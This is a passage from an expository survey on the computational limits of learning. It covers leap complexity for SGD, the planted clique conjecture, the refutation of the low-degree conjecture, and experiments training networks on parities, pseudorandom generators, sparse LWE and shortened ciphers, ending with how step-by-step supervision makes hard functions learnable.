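Abbe and Sandon use a symmetry argument for networks with random initial weights. Such a network treats all input positions alike, so learning a particular parity is as hard for it as learning a random parity on the same number of bits. The limit for random targets therefore also applies to a typical fixed target. This argument still needs noisy gradients and large batches. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD from random weights also fails without noise, but this remains unproved.

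### Functions that gradient descent learns step by step

A large parity gives gradient descent nothing to start from. Some other functions contain simpler parts that it can find first. Suppose that the inputs are d random values of ±1, and compare two targets:

z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions depend on four of the d inputs, and the learner has to find out which four. The first is a parity, and the second is a staircase, in which each term adds one new variable to the term before it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain why the staircase is much easier for a neural network. At the start of training, z₁ correlates with the label on its own, so gradient descent soon finds it. Once some neurons respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easier to detect, and z₃ and z₄ follow in the same way. In the parity, no set of one, two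 or three variables correlates with the label, so the network has to find all four at once.

They measure this difficulty by a function's leap. To compute it, we put the function's terms in some order and count how many new variables each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes it as small as possible. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, for example, the terms introduce one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4.

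Their conjecture is that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about d steps for a function with leap 1, and about d^(L−1) steps for a function with a larger leap L. It covers functions of a fixed number of variables and almost every choice of the terms' coefficients. The table shows what this means for 100 inputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Steps for d = 100 |
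|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1 million |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10 billion |

Adding the term z₁z₂z₃ to a parity of six variables thus makes training about a million times faster. Kernel methods, which use fixed features instead of learning them, don't benefit from such terms. They need on the order of d⁴ examples and as many features to learn either of the four-variable functions, and d⁴ is 100 million when d = 100.

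The conjecture has been proved only in part so far. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and for networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time with slightly modified gradient steps. They also proved a matching lower bound for algorithms that receive only noisy correlations between the label and functions of the input, the information that the gradient of a squared error provides.

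In one simulation, a network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons was trained on a sum of four terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, where each term contained all the variables of the one before. The error stayed nearly constant for long periods and fell each time the network found the next group of variables. During such a plateau, the error alone doesn't show whether training has failed or is about to find the next term.

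### Finding a hidden clique

The planted clique problem shows a gap between having enough data and having enough time. A clique is a set of nodes in a graph that are all joined to each other. We create a random graph by joining each pair of n nodes with probability 1/2, then choose k nodes at random and join every pair of them. The problem is to find those k nodes from the finished graph alone.

Cliques that occur by chance in a random graph of n nodes almost never have more than about 2 log₂ n nodes. For 10,000 nodes that is about 27, so an algorithm with unlimited time could identify a larger planted clique. But an exhaustive search would have to check about 10^80 sets of 27 nodes.

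The simplest fast method picks the nodes with the most neighbours. Each node in a random graph of 10,000 nodes has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. Belonging to an 800-node clique gives a node about 400 extra neighbours, which is easy to notice, but belonging to a 100-node clique adds only about 50. Other methods use the whole graph at once. One computes the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix and detects planted cliques down to about √n nodes, or 100 here.

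Researchers have since lowered the constant in front of √n. In 2015, Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari reached 0.61√n with a message-passing algorithm that takes little more time than reading the graph. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), Kunisky and Mao reached 0.332√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. For a graph with 10,000 nodes, these formulas give cliques of 61 and 33 nodes, but these sizes are only a rough guide because the theorems describe what happens as n grows.

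Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov published a trick in 1998 that lowers the constant further. Suppose that a clique of 33 nodes is hidden among 10,000, and we guess two of its members. About a quarter of all nodes, or 2,500, are neighbours of both, including the other 31 members. Since 31 is 0.62 times the square root of 2,500, the remaining clique is just large enough for the message-passing algorithm to find. A random pair lies in the clique about once in 95,000 tries. In general, each halving of the clique's size multiplies the running time by about n.

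At 10,000 nodes, fast methods therefore come close to the limit of 27 nodes. The gap appears in larger graphs. With 10^12 nodes, a clique of more than about 80 nodes is identifiable, but Kunisky and Mao's method needs one of about 332,000. No known polynomial-time algorithm works when the clique grows more slowly than √n. According to the planted clique conjecture, none exists, at least when k is below n^(1/2−ε) for some constant ε > 0.

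The planted clique conjecture had not been refuted as of November 2026. That month, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) described a public-key encryption system based on the conjecture and a second assumption about noisy linear equations. The system requires the clique problem to be hard even for algorithms that take time n^((log n)^α), for some constant α between 0 and 1, which is somewhat more than polynomial time but less than the n^O(log n) time of exhaustive search.

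Much of the support for the conjecture comes from unconditional proofs that particular kinds of algorithms fail. Such proofs exist for statistical-query algorithms, for a standard form of random search, and for the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the search for a clique with a series of increasingly accurate convex optimization problems. Kunisky and Mao note that the sum-of-squares proofs don't quite cover every clique size that grows more slowly than √n.

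### Evidence from low-degree polynomials

Another kind of restricted algorithm computes a low-degree polynomial of the data. For the clique problem, we can give each pair of nodes the value +1 if they are joined and −1 if not. For every set of three nodes, we multiply the values of its three pairs, then add up the products to get a polynomial of degree 3.

In a random graph with 10,000 nodes, the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 408,000. A planted clique of 200 nodes contains about 1.3 million triangles, each of which adds 1 to the sum, so the clique raises the average by more than three standard deviations. A clique of 100 nodes raises it by only 0.4 standard deviations, which is too little for a reliable test. Kunisky and Mao detect smaller cliques by applying the same idea to larger patterns than triangles.

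The low-degree method measures how well polynomials up to a given degree can detect hidden structure. A polynomial's advantage is the difference between its averages with and without the structure, divided by its standard deviation without it. If no polynomial of degree slightly above log n has a large advantage, theorists treat this as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the structure. For planted clique, the advantage stays small when the clique size k is far below √n, which matches the limit of the known algorithms. The method gives similar predictions for many other statistical problems.

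In 2018, Samuel Hopkins proposed a general conjecture to justify this kind of evidence. For graphs, the conjecture is that a bounded advantage rules out every reliable polynomial-time test if three conditions hold. Without the hidden structure, every edge must be an independent coin flip. The structure must not depend on how we number the nodes. A constant fraction of the edges must also be replaced with new coin flips.

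The last condition excludes algorithms that depend on exact equations. Gaussian elimination solves noiseless parities that low-degree polynomials can't detect. Lattice reduction, the method that recovers a cosine neuron from almost noiseless examples, also solves some problems that are predicted to be hard because low-degree polynomials fail on them.

### Algebra that survives noise

The noise condition turned out not to be enough. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a stronger form of Hopkins's conjecture that also covers algorithms slower than polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the polynomial-time form.

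Mao constructs graphs in which every node has a hidden vector of bits, and a secret formula computes each edge from the vectors of its two ends. For any chosen whole number r ≥ 3, any set of up to a constant times (log n)^(r−1) edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so every polynomial of up to that degree has an advantage of exactly zero.

A simple test still recognizes these graphs:

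1. Choose a few anchor nodes, a number proportional to log n, and about √n other nodes.
2. For each of the other nodes, list which anchors it is joined to, as a string of bits. Extend the list with the products of small groups of these bits.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the lists add up to zero modulo 2.

In a random graph, almost certainly no group of the lists adds up to zero. In Mao's graphs, all the entries come from low-degree polynomials in the nodes' hidden data. There are too few independent polynomials of this kind for so many lists to be independent, so some of the lists must add up to zero.

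The test still works with noise because each list depends on few edges. With 40 anchors and 1% of edges replaced, for example, about 67% of the lists contain no replaced edge, and these lists are enough to produce a sum of zero. The test works for any noise rate up to some positive constant, and its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

Mao designed these graphs to defeat low-degree polynomials, and the test doesn't help find planted cliques. The low-degree evidence for the planted clique conjecture is still a valid theorem about polynomials. But the refutation removes the general principle that would have turned such theorems into predictions about all efficient algorithms. Anyone who relies on low-degree evidence now also needs a reason to think the problem has no hidden algebraic structure, and Mao leaves open how to state that condition precisely. This affects cryptography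 too, since Ghosal and colleagues support their assumption about noisy equations partly with lower bounds for low-degree polynomials.

According to Mao's statement on the use of AI, several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction and the argument behind the test, and GPT 6 helped make the test faster.

An AI system that can write and run programs can also get around the limits on gradient descent. Those limits matter if training has to store a 100-bit parity in a network's weights. But the system can read 150 noiseless examples, write a program for Gaussian elimination, and run it in under a second without changing its weights. The cryptographic hardness results still apply to the system, because they cover every efficient procedure.

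## Experiments on networks trained on hard functions

Much of ordinary training falls outside the theorems about gradient descent, but researchers have trained ordinary networks on hard functions of particular sizes, including parities, random number generators and ciphers.

### Parities of a few bits

Ordinary training fails on large parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied an easier task, in which the label is the parity of only k of the n input bits. Trying every set of k bits takes about n^k steps, and statistical-query theory implies that gradient descent with noisy gradients can't do much better.

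They tested 15 network designs, from two-layer networks with up to 1,000 neurons to single neurons with a sine activation. The inputs had n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, the parities depended on k = 2, 3 or 4 of them, and every training step used fresh random examples. A design passed if, for at least one learning rate, at least 5 of 25 runs classified 8,192 test examples perfectly within 100,000 steps. All 15 designs passed for every combination of n and k, even with one example per step. Small transformers (the architecture behind large language models) also learned the parities, but only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k.

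In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that training was not a random search, despite the resemblance. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, yet none of a million runs did. A random search would also take fewer steps in a wider network, which could test more sets of bits at once, but extra width soon stopped reducing the number of steps.

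The gradient is larger for the relevant bits from the start of training. Suppose there are five inputs of ±1, the label is x₁x₂, and a single ReLU neuron starts with every weight equal to 1. If training maximizes the correlation between the neuron's output and the label, the gradient for each weight is the average of x₁x₂xᵢ over all 32 input combinations, counting 0 whenever the neuron is inactive. This average is 3/16 for the weights of x₁ and x₂ and −1/16 for the other three, so the two relevant weights move three times as far in the first step.

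The difference shrinks quickly as n and k grow. With 51 inputs and a parity of four of them, the pushes have sizes of about 0.0011 and 0.00007, and it takes on the order of a million examples to tell them apart. But small pushes add up over many steps. Barak and colleagues plotted individual weights and found that the relevant ones grew steadily while the error stayed flat. The error fell only once these weights had overtaken all the others.

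The networks also learned from data with some wrong labels, on which Gaussian elimination would have failed. When trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples, some networks first memorized the examples and learned the parity only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Later theory supports this account. In 2024, Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can learn these parities from about n^(k−1) examples, in line with the leap conjecture.

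### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Everyday software often uses generators that pass statistical tests but make no claim to be cryptographically secure. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last:

x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) mod m

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2 and so on.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the networks on values of a and c that were not in the training data, so a network had to infer the rule from earlier numbers in the sequence. For m = 2,048, one layer with one attention head (the part of a transformer that selects which earlier positions to use) was enough. Two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to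 2^32. The amount of the sequence they needed to see grew roughly as m^(1/4), so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many numbers.

The networks exploited a known weakness of these generators. When m is a power of two, the last bit repeats every two steps, the last two bits every four, and the last three every eight. In the example, 8, 11 and 10 come eight places before 0, 3 and 2 respectively, and share the same last three bits with them. A trained network looked back by the largest power of two that fitted into the sequence so far, copied the low bits from that position, and used other positions to work out the high bits. Its accuracy therefore jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When Tao and colleagues restricted its attention to the most important position, it still copied the low bits but no longer got the high ones right.

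Six-layer networks could also handle moduli up to 2^16 that were missing from the training data. In a four-layer network, one attention head estimated the modulus from the largest number so far. When Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output for a modulus of 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the real modulus was 2,048.

This is real learning of a rule, but algebra is far more efficient. If m is a known power of two and the generator runs through all m values before repeating, three consecutive numbers are enough to calculate a and c. In the example, the differences between the first three numbers are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave remainder 3 when divided by 16, which gives a = 5.

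*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies permuted congruential generators, which keep the number above secret and output a scrambled, shortened version of it. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses one with a 128-bit state by default. Tao and Barkeshli used states of 14 to 22 bits, transformers with up to 52 million parameters, and up to about 5 billion training numbers. For 16-bit states, networks trained on one type of generator nearly always predicted the next output correctly after seeing 128 outputs, again for unseen values of a and c. A single network trained on several types was correct more than 90% of the time after 512 outputs.

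The context needed for 90% accuracy grew as ½√m, from 128 outputs at m = 2^16 to 1,024 at m = 2^22. Scrambling thus made the generators harder to predict, but the networks could still predict them. Even when given only the top bit of each 16-bit number from a simpler generator, a network predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy.

Transformers can represent more complicated generators than these. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can run the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. The proof constructs the weights directly, so it doesn't show that training would find them. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

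### Attacks on learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) equations are a harder target, since cryptographers rely on them for security. *SALSA* (2022) trains a transformer to predict the right-hand side b of such an equation from its coefficients a. The attack then uses the trained network to find the secret s, whose entries are all 0 or 1.

The network only has to predict somewhat better than chance. Suppose q = 101 and we add 50 to the third coefficient. The correct right-hand side shifts by 50, about half of q, if the third entry of the secret is 1, and stays the same if the entry is 0. Comparing the network's predictions before and after the change, over many equations, reveals the entry.

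These attacks target sparse secrets, in which most entries are 0. Some systems for computing on encrypted data use such secrets for speed. The first version of SALSA recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which only three were 1. There are only 341,376 such secrets with 128 entries, so exhaustive search would also find them. The attack also needed millions of equations with the same secret, which a real eavesdropper is unlikely to collect.

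Later versions first apply lattice reduction, a classical method that combines equations to make most coefficients small. This helps because networks learn poorly when the sum a·s is large enough to wrap around q. It also lets the attacker generate millions of training examples from only 4n equations. VERDE, a 2023 version, recovered secrets with 63 ones among 512 entries, for a 41-bit q. A later version, FRESCA, reached 1,024 entries with a 50-bit q.

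Reduction leaves some coefficients large, and researchers call the matching entries of the secret "cruel" and the rest "cool". Networks trained on reduced data had recovered secrets with at most three ones among the cruel entries. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) raised this to eight by using more data and showing the network the same examples many times. They trained four-layer transformers on up to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, which took about five days on one graphics processor (GPU). The table gives the largest number of ones in any secret that each method recovered. Cool & Cruel, an attack that doesn't use a neural network, tries all likely values of the cruel entries and then works out the cool entries.

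| Entries in secret | Bits in q | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier trained networks | Cool & Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | 28 | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | 41 | 75 | 63 | 60 |

These records are the best results from 80 trained models, and a secret with few ones among its cruel bits is easier to recover. Typical success rates improved too. For a 20-bit q, Alfarano and colleagues estimate that their method recovers 98% of secrets with 33 ones among 256 entries, compared with 33% for VERDE. Preparing all the data by lattice reduction took about 42 million hours of processor time, nearly all of it for this setting.

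The attacks don't threaten standard encryption. The smallest version of Kyber, the LWE-based system that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, has secrets with 512 entries, of which about 350 are nonzero on average. It also uses a 12-bit q, and a small q makes lattice reduction less effective.

### How the trained attacks compare with classical ones

Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, tested several attacks on problems with Kyber's dimensions and modulus but much sparser secrets. SALSA and Cool & Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. The standard primal attack, which turns the equations into a search for an unusually short lattice vector, recovered none in over 1,100 hours. Cool & Cruel ranked first in the benchmark and SALSA second.

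Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues showed in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* that the primal attack does much better with well-chosen parameters. They used a variant called Guess + Verify, which guesses some entries of the secret, solves for the rest and checks the result. On one of the Kyber-sized problems, it succeeded in five of six attempts within six hours, using a 96-core processor and one GPU. Cool & Cruel had succeeded in two of ten attempts, taking at least 28.1 hours on 161 processor cores and 256 older GPUs.

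Pulles and Vié found in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs* that Guess + Verify has a significantly higher success rate than Cool & Cruel on almost all the benchmark problems. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Slicer for Batch-CVP* that the plain primal attack held the practical records for LWE in general.

Classical attacks therefore beat Cool & Cruel, which had beaten SALSA. Alfarano and colleagues have since greatly improved the trained attack, but they compare it with Cool & Cruel and earlier networks, not with Guess + Verify, so their records don't show that trained networks outperform the best classical methods.

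It is also unclear whether the networks have found a new kind of weakness. According to Karenin and colleagues, Cool & Cruel is a special case of an attack from 2017, and SALSA trains its networks on the same reduced lattice data. The networks appear to learn a statistical test much like the one in the 2017 attack.

### Recognizing shortened ciphers

A block cipher scrambles a block of text by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained neural networks to attack Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds.

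Each example was a pair of encrypted blocks. In half the examples, the two original blocks differed in one particular bit, and in the other half they were unrelated. A network with residual connections, which let layers pass their inputs forward unchanged, learned from 10 million pairs to tell the two kinds apart. Gohr compared it with a classical method based only on which bits differ between the two encrypted blocks.

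| Rounds | Network's accuracy | Classical method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so both methods barely beat chance after eight rounds. But even a small advantage is useful in cryptanalysis, because an attacker can combine many pairs. Gohr used the networks to recover keys for 11 rounds with work equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack.

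In this case, the network had found information that the classical comparison missed. In 2021, Adrien Benamira and colleagues worked out much of what it had learned. It was effectively estimating differences between the blocks one or two rounds before the end, and a method without neural networks could do this almost as accurately. In 2022, Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the key-recovery attack to 13 rounds, still well short of the full 22.

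### Predicting text forward and backward

If a function is easy to compute and hard to invert, its inputs and outputs should be easier to predict in one order than in the other. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) looked for such an asymmetry in ordinary text. They trained some models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and others to predict the previous one, and compared the models' average log-perplexity, which is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability a model gives to the correct token.

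A perfect predictor would predict text equally well forward and backward. For any two pieces of text A and B, P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B), because both sides are the probability of seeing A followed by B. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that large enough models perform differently in the two directions. They describe the difference as subtle but very consistent across languages, model sizes and training times, and they explain it by a combination of computational complexity and sparsity.

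Factoring shows how computational complexity can make text harder to predict backward than forward. Suppose a text consists of lines such as "89 × 97 = 8633", with two random primes in increasing order followed by their product. A forward model can't predict the primes, but it can multiply them to predict the product. A backward model starts with the product and has to factor it to predict the primes. With 1,024-bit primes, the backward model would do much worse than the forward model unless it could factor efficiently.

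The small difference between forward and backward models on real text is much weaker evidence of computational hardness than a failure to factor would be. The two models have to learn different rules, and one set of rules could take more data or a larger network to learn.

### Epiplexity

Ordinary information theory ignores computing time, so it can't describe the difference between multiplying and factoring. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that takes it into account. An observer describes some random data X with a program P, which assigns probabilities to possible data and must run within a time limit. The total length of the description is

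length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The observer uses the program that minimizes this total. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data still look to this observer.

A million fair coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign every sequence the same probability. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can try every seed, and so needs little more than 128 bits plus a short program to describe the output. For an efficient observer, the output is like coin flips, with almost no epiplexity and nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy. If an efficient program could describe the output noticeably more briefly, it would distinguish the generator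 from random bits.

Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates artificial financial crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover how they arise, so the data can have high epiplexity. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, most of that epiplexity can disappear. Unlike classical information, epiplexity can also change with the order of the data, as the factoring example would suggest.

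Data with high epiplexity aren't necessarily useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that the measure counts the structure in a model whether or not it matters for a given task. Epiplexity is also hard to measure in practice, because finding the best program is a hard search problem. A trained network provides one possible program, but a better training method might find a shorter description of the same data.

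### The reversal curse

Language models show a more striking asymmetry when they recall facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented celebrities. One statement, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given the description, a model trained on such statements was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

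This failure isn't evidence that the reverse question is computationally hard. The facts form a short list of names and descriptions, and a program can search the list in either direction. Different training also reduces the problem:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% of answers right on one reversal task, while Llama got none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.
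- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both the original text and a reversed copy that kept names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

No change of this kind could make a one-way function easy to invert, because its reversed pairs are the self-made training pairs discussed earlier, and every efficient learner fails on them.

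### Drawing conclusions from small experiments

A network's failure on a function may come from the way it was trained. Tao and Barkeshli trained a network from random weights on generators with 20-bit states. After 75,000 steps, it predicted the 640th output with 4% accuracy. When they started from a network that had already learned generators with 18-bit states, accuracy rose without the long plateau and was much higher after the same number of steps.

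Without lattice reduction, earlier networks had failed to recover LWE secrets with more than three ones. Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with six ones among 64 entries by showing a network 50 million examples 20 times each. Gohr's ordinary training method also failed at eight rounds of Speck. The 51.4% in the table came from training in stages, starting with an easier version of the task.

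Success on small problems doesn't show how the difficulty grows either. Barak and colleagues found that training times for sparse parities followed a power of n when n was small, but that the exponent increased for larger n. Experiments over a narrow range of sizes can easily miss such a change. For example, n⁴ grows by a factor of 81 between n = 10 and n = 30. An exponential that increases by about 24.6% for each added bit grows by the same factor over that range, and if the two curves start at the same value, they differ by less than a factor of two at n = 20. By n = 300, n⁴ has grown by a factor of 810,000 and the exponential by more than 10^27.

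How we define success can also change the forecast of how much context a network needs. For Tao and Barkeshli's generators, the context needed for 90% accuracy grows as ½√m. Extended to the 128-bit state of NumPy's generator, this means a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs. But if success means beating random guessing by a fixed factor, the required context grows roughly as m^(1/3), which suggests about 7 × 10^12 outputs, ignoring constant factors. Both forecasts extrapolate to 128 bits from results for at most 22 bits.

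Neither forecast measures how hard the generator is to break. In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues published a classical attack that recovers the 128-bit state from 64 outputs, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack must be given the multiplier a, which the networks infer, but NumPy's multiplier is public.

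## Extra information that makes a hard function learnable

The classical attack on NumPy's generator relies on knowing the multiplier. Extra information can also make some other learning problems feasible that are infeasible from labelled examples alone. For instance, a teacher might show the steps that lead from each input to its label.

### Learning a parity in two-bit steps

Suppose that a rule computes the parity of 50 unknown bits out of 100. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50 bits, and the gradient of the final error reveals almost nothing about which choice is right. We can make the problem easier by splitting the parity into two-bit steps. Here is a small case with eight bits, where bits 2, 3, 5 and 7 count and the input is 11010010:

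| Step | Sum modulo 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ + x₃ = 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 2 | x₅ + x₇ = 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Step 1 + step 2 = 1 + 1 | 0 |

The learner sees the input and the labels 1, 1 and 0, but not which values each step adds. It can find them by testing every pair of earlier values. A parity of 50 bits takes 49 steps, and each step adds two of at most 148 earlier values. There are therefore at most 10,878 pairs to test per step, or about 533,000 in total. A wrong pair fits 30 random examples with a probability of about one in a billion, so 30 examples are almost always enough.

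Gaussian elimination can also solve this problem without the steps, as long as no label is wrong. But Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that the steps make such parities learnable by gradient descent. Their theorem covers a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. The network's size and the number of updates are polynomial in the number of bits and 1/ε, where ε is the error. The training data must include a label for every step, and each step can depend on only a constant number of earlier values.

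During training, the network receives the correct results of earlier steps. Afterwards it has to use its own results, so mistakes can accumulate. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of all the steps. With 49 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the chance is at most 4.9%.

The theorem extends to every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, if the training data include a label for every gate. Without these labels, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

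Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on parities of half the input bits. For 32-bit inputs, a transformer trained with the steps easily learned the task, while one trained without them had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

Intermediate steps can make even decryption learnable, because they can reveal the key. In Kearns and Valiant's version of RSA, decrypting with the secret exponent 5069 means multiplying eight numbers from a list of repeated squares. If a worked example shows the running product after each multiplication, an eavesdropper can test which number on the list leads to each new product, and so recover the exponent. The eavesdropper could not have produced this worked example without the key.

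### Applying one rule many times

Language models write an answer one token at a time, using the same network for each token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a general version of this process in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A rule reads a string, adds a symbol to the end, and repeats this T times. The last symbol is the answer, and the added symbols before it are the chain of thought. The learner trains either on complete strings or on inputs and final answers only. In both cases, it is evaluated only on its final answers.

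For example, suppose the rule reads the last three bits and outputs 1 if the first plus the second minus the third is at least 1. Starting from 110, it appends 1, 0, 1 and 0. A learner that sees the complete string gets four labelled examples of one threshold rule: 110 gives 1, 101 gives 0, 010 gives 1, and 101 gives 0. Each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, so linear programming can find weights that fit. A learner that sees only the final 0 doesn't know which bits the rule read in the later steps, so it can't write down the inequalities.

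Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved that learning from complete strings takes polynomial time under two conditions. A polynomial-time algorithm must be able to fit the rule to examples of single steps. The class of rules must also have a polynomial VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of steps, whereas it can grow in proportion to T when the learner sees only final answers.

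A learner with unlimited time needs only about d² examples to learn threshold rules that read the last d bits, even if it sees only final answers. But no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can succeed from final answers alone if threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. Such circuits are hard to learn if RSA is hard to invert.

In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) proved the same hardness from a weaker assumption. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm learns iterated threshold rules from final answers.

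The proof shows that one threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can simulate any threshold circuit. In the earlier simulation, the number of steps grew exponentially with the circuit's depth. The new one takes on the order of s² steps for a circuit with s gates, regardless of depth.

The difficulty is that the rule uses the same weights at every step. If it computes one gate at step 2 and another at step 5, the weight between them is the rule's weight on the bit three places back. Any other two gates three steps apart would have to share this weight. Magen and colleagues therefore compute the gates at steps whose differences are all distinct. For four gates, steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work because their differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 would not work because three pairs differ by 1.

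The same simulation shows that linear programming, given enough complete strings, can train a single threshold rule to predict the output of any polynomial-time program. In an experiment with ReLU instead of thresholds, Magen and colleagues recorded every intermediate value in an image classifier for 4,000 images. A single neuron trained on these records agreed with the classifier on 99.5% of new images.

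### Correct steps from different sources

These theorems assume all the worked examples follow the same rule, but real collections combine solutions by many people and programs. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider sources that always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps. Each source uses an iterated threshold rule, which would be easy to learn from that source's solutions alone.

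Two sources are enough to make learning hard, even if every solution is labeled with its source. In the proof, the first source solves only problems whose answer is 0, and its steps on those problems reveal nothing beyond the answer. The second source does the same for problems whose answer is 1, so the steps never help. The result assumes either that certain lattice problems are hard for subexponential-time quantum algorithms or that local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist.

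If a randomly chosen source solves each problem and the solutions are labeled by source, the learner can keep only the solutions from one source. Without these labels, learning is hard under the same assumptions, at least when the number of sources grows slowly with d.

Learning becomes easy again if the learner can ask for step-by-step solutions. It starts with many problems and their final answers. In each round, it picks a batch of problems and receives solutions to all of them from a single source, which may change between rounds. Boosting then combines the predictors from different rounds. The number of solutions needed per round doesn't depend on the target error, although a smaller error requires more final answers and slightly more rounds.

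### Choosing the inputs

A learner that can choose its inputs can learn a parity without seeing the intermediate steps. An input with a single 1 has label 1 exactly when the parity includes that bit. One hundred such membership queries, one per bit, therefore identify any parity on 100 bits.

A learner that can make queries can also solve learning parity with noise, even if repeating a query always gives the same answer. As in Goldreich and Levin's proof, the learner compares the labels of many random inputs with and without one bit flipped, then takes a majority vote to determine whether the parity includes that bit.

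Random examples can be enough if the inputs are not uniform. If each of 100 bits is 1 with probability 1/100, about 37% of inputs contain exactly one 1. After about 1,400 noiseless examples on average, every bit has been the only 1 in an input at least once, which identifies the parity. With uniformly random inputs, only about one in 10^28 contains exactly one 1.

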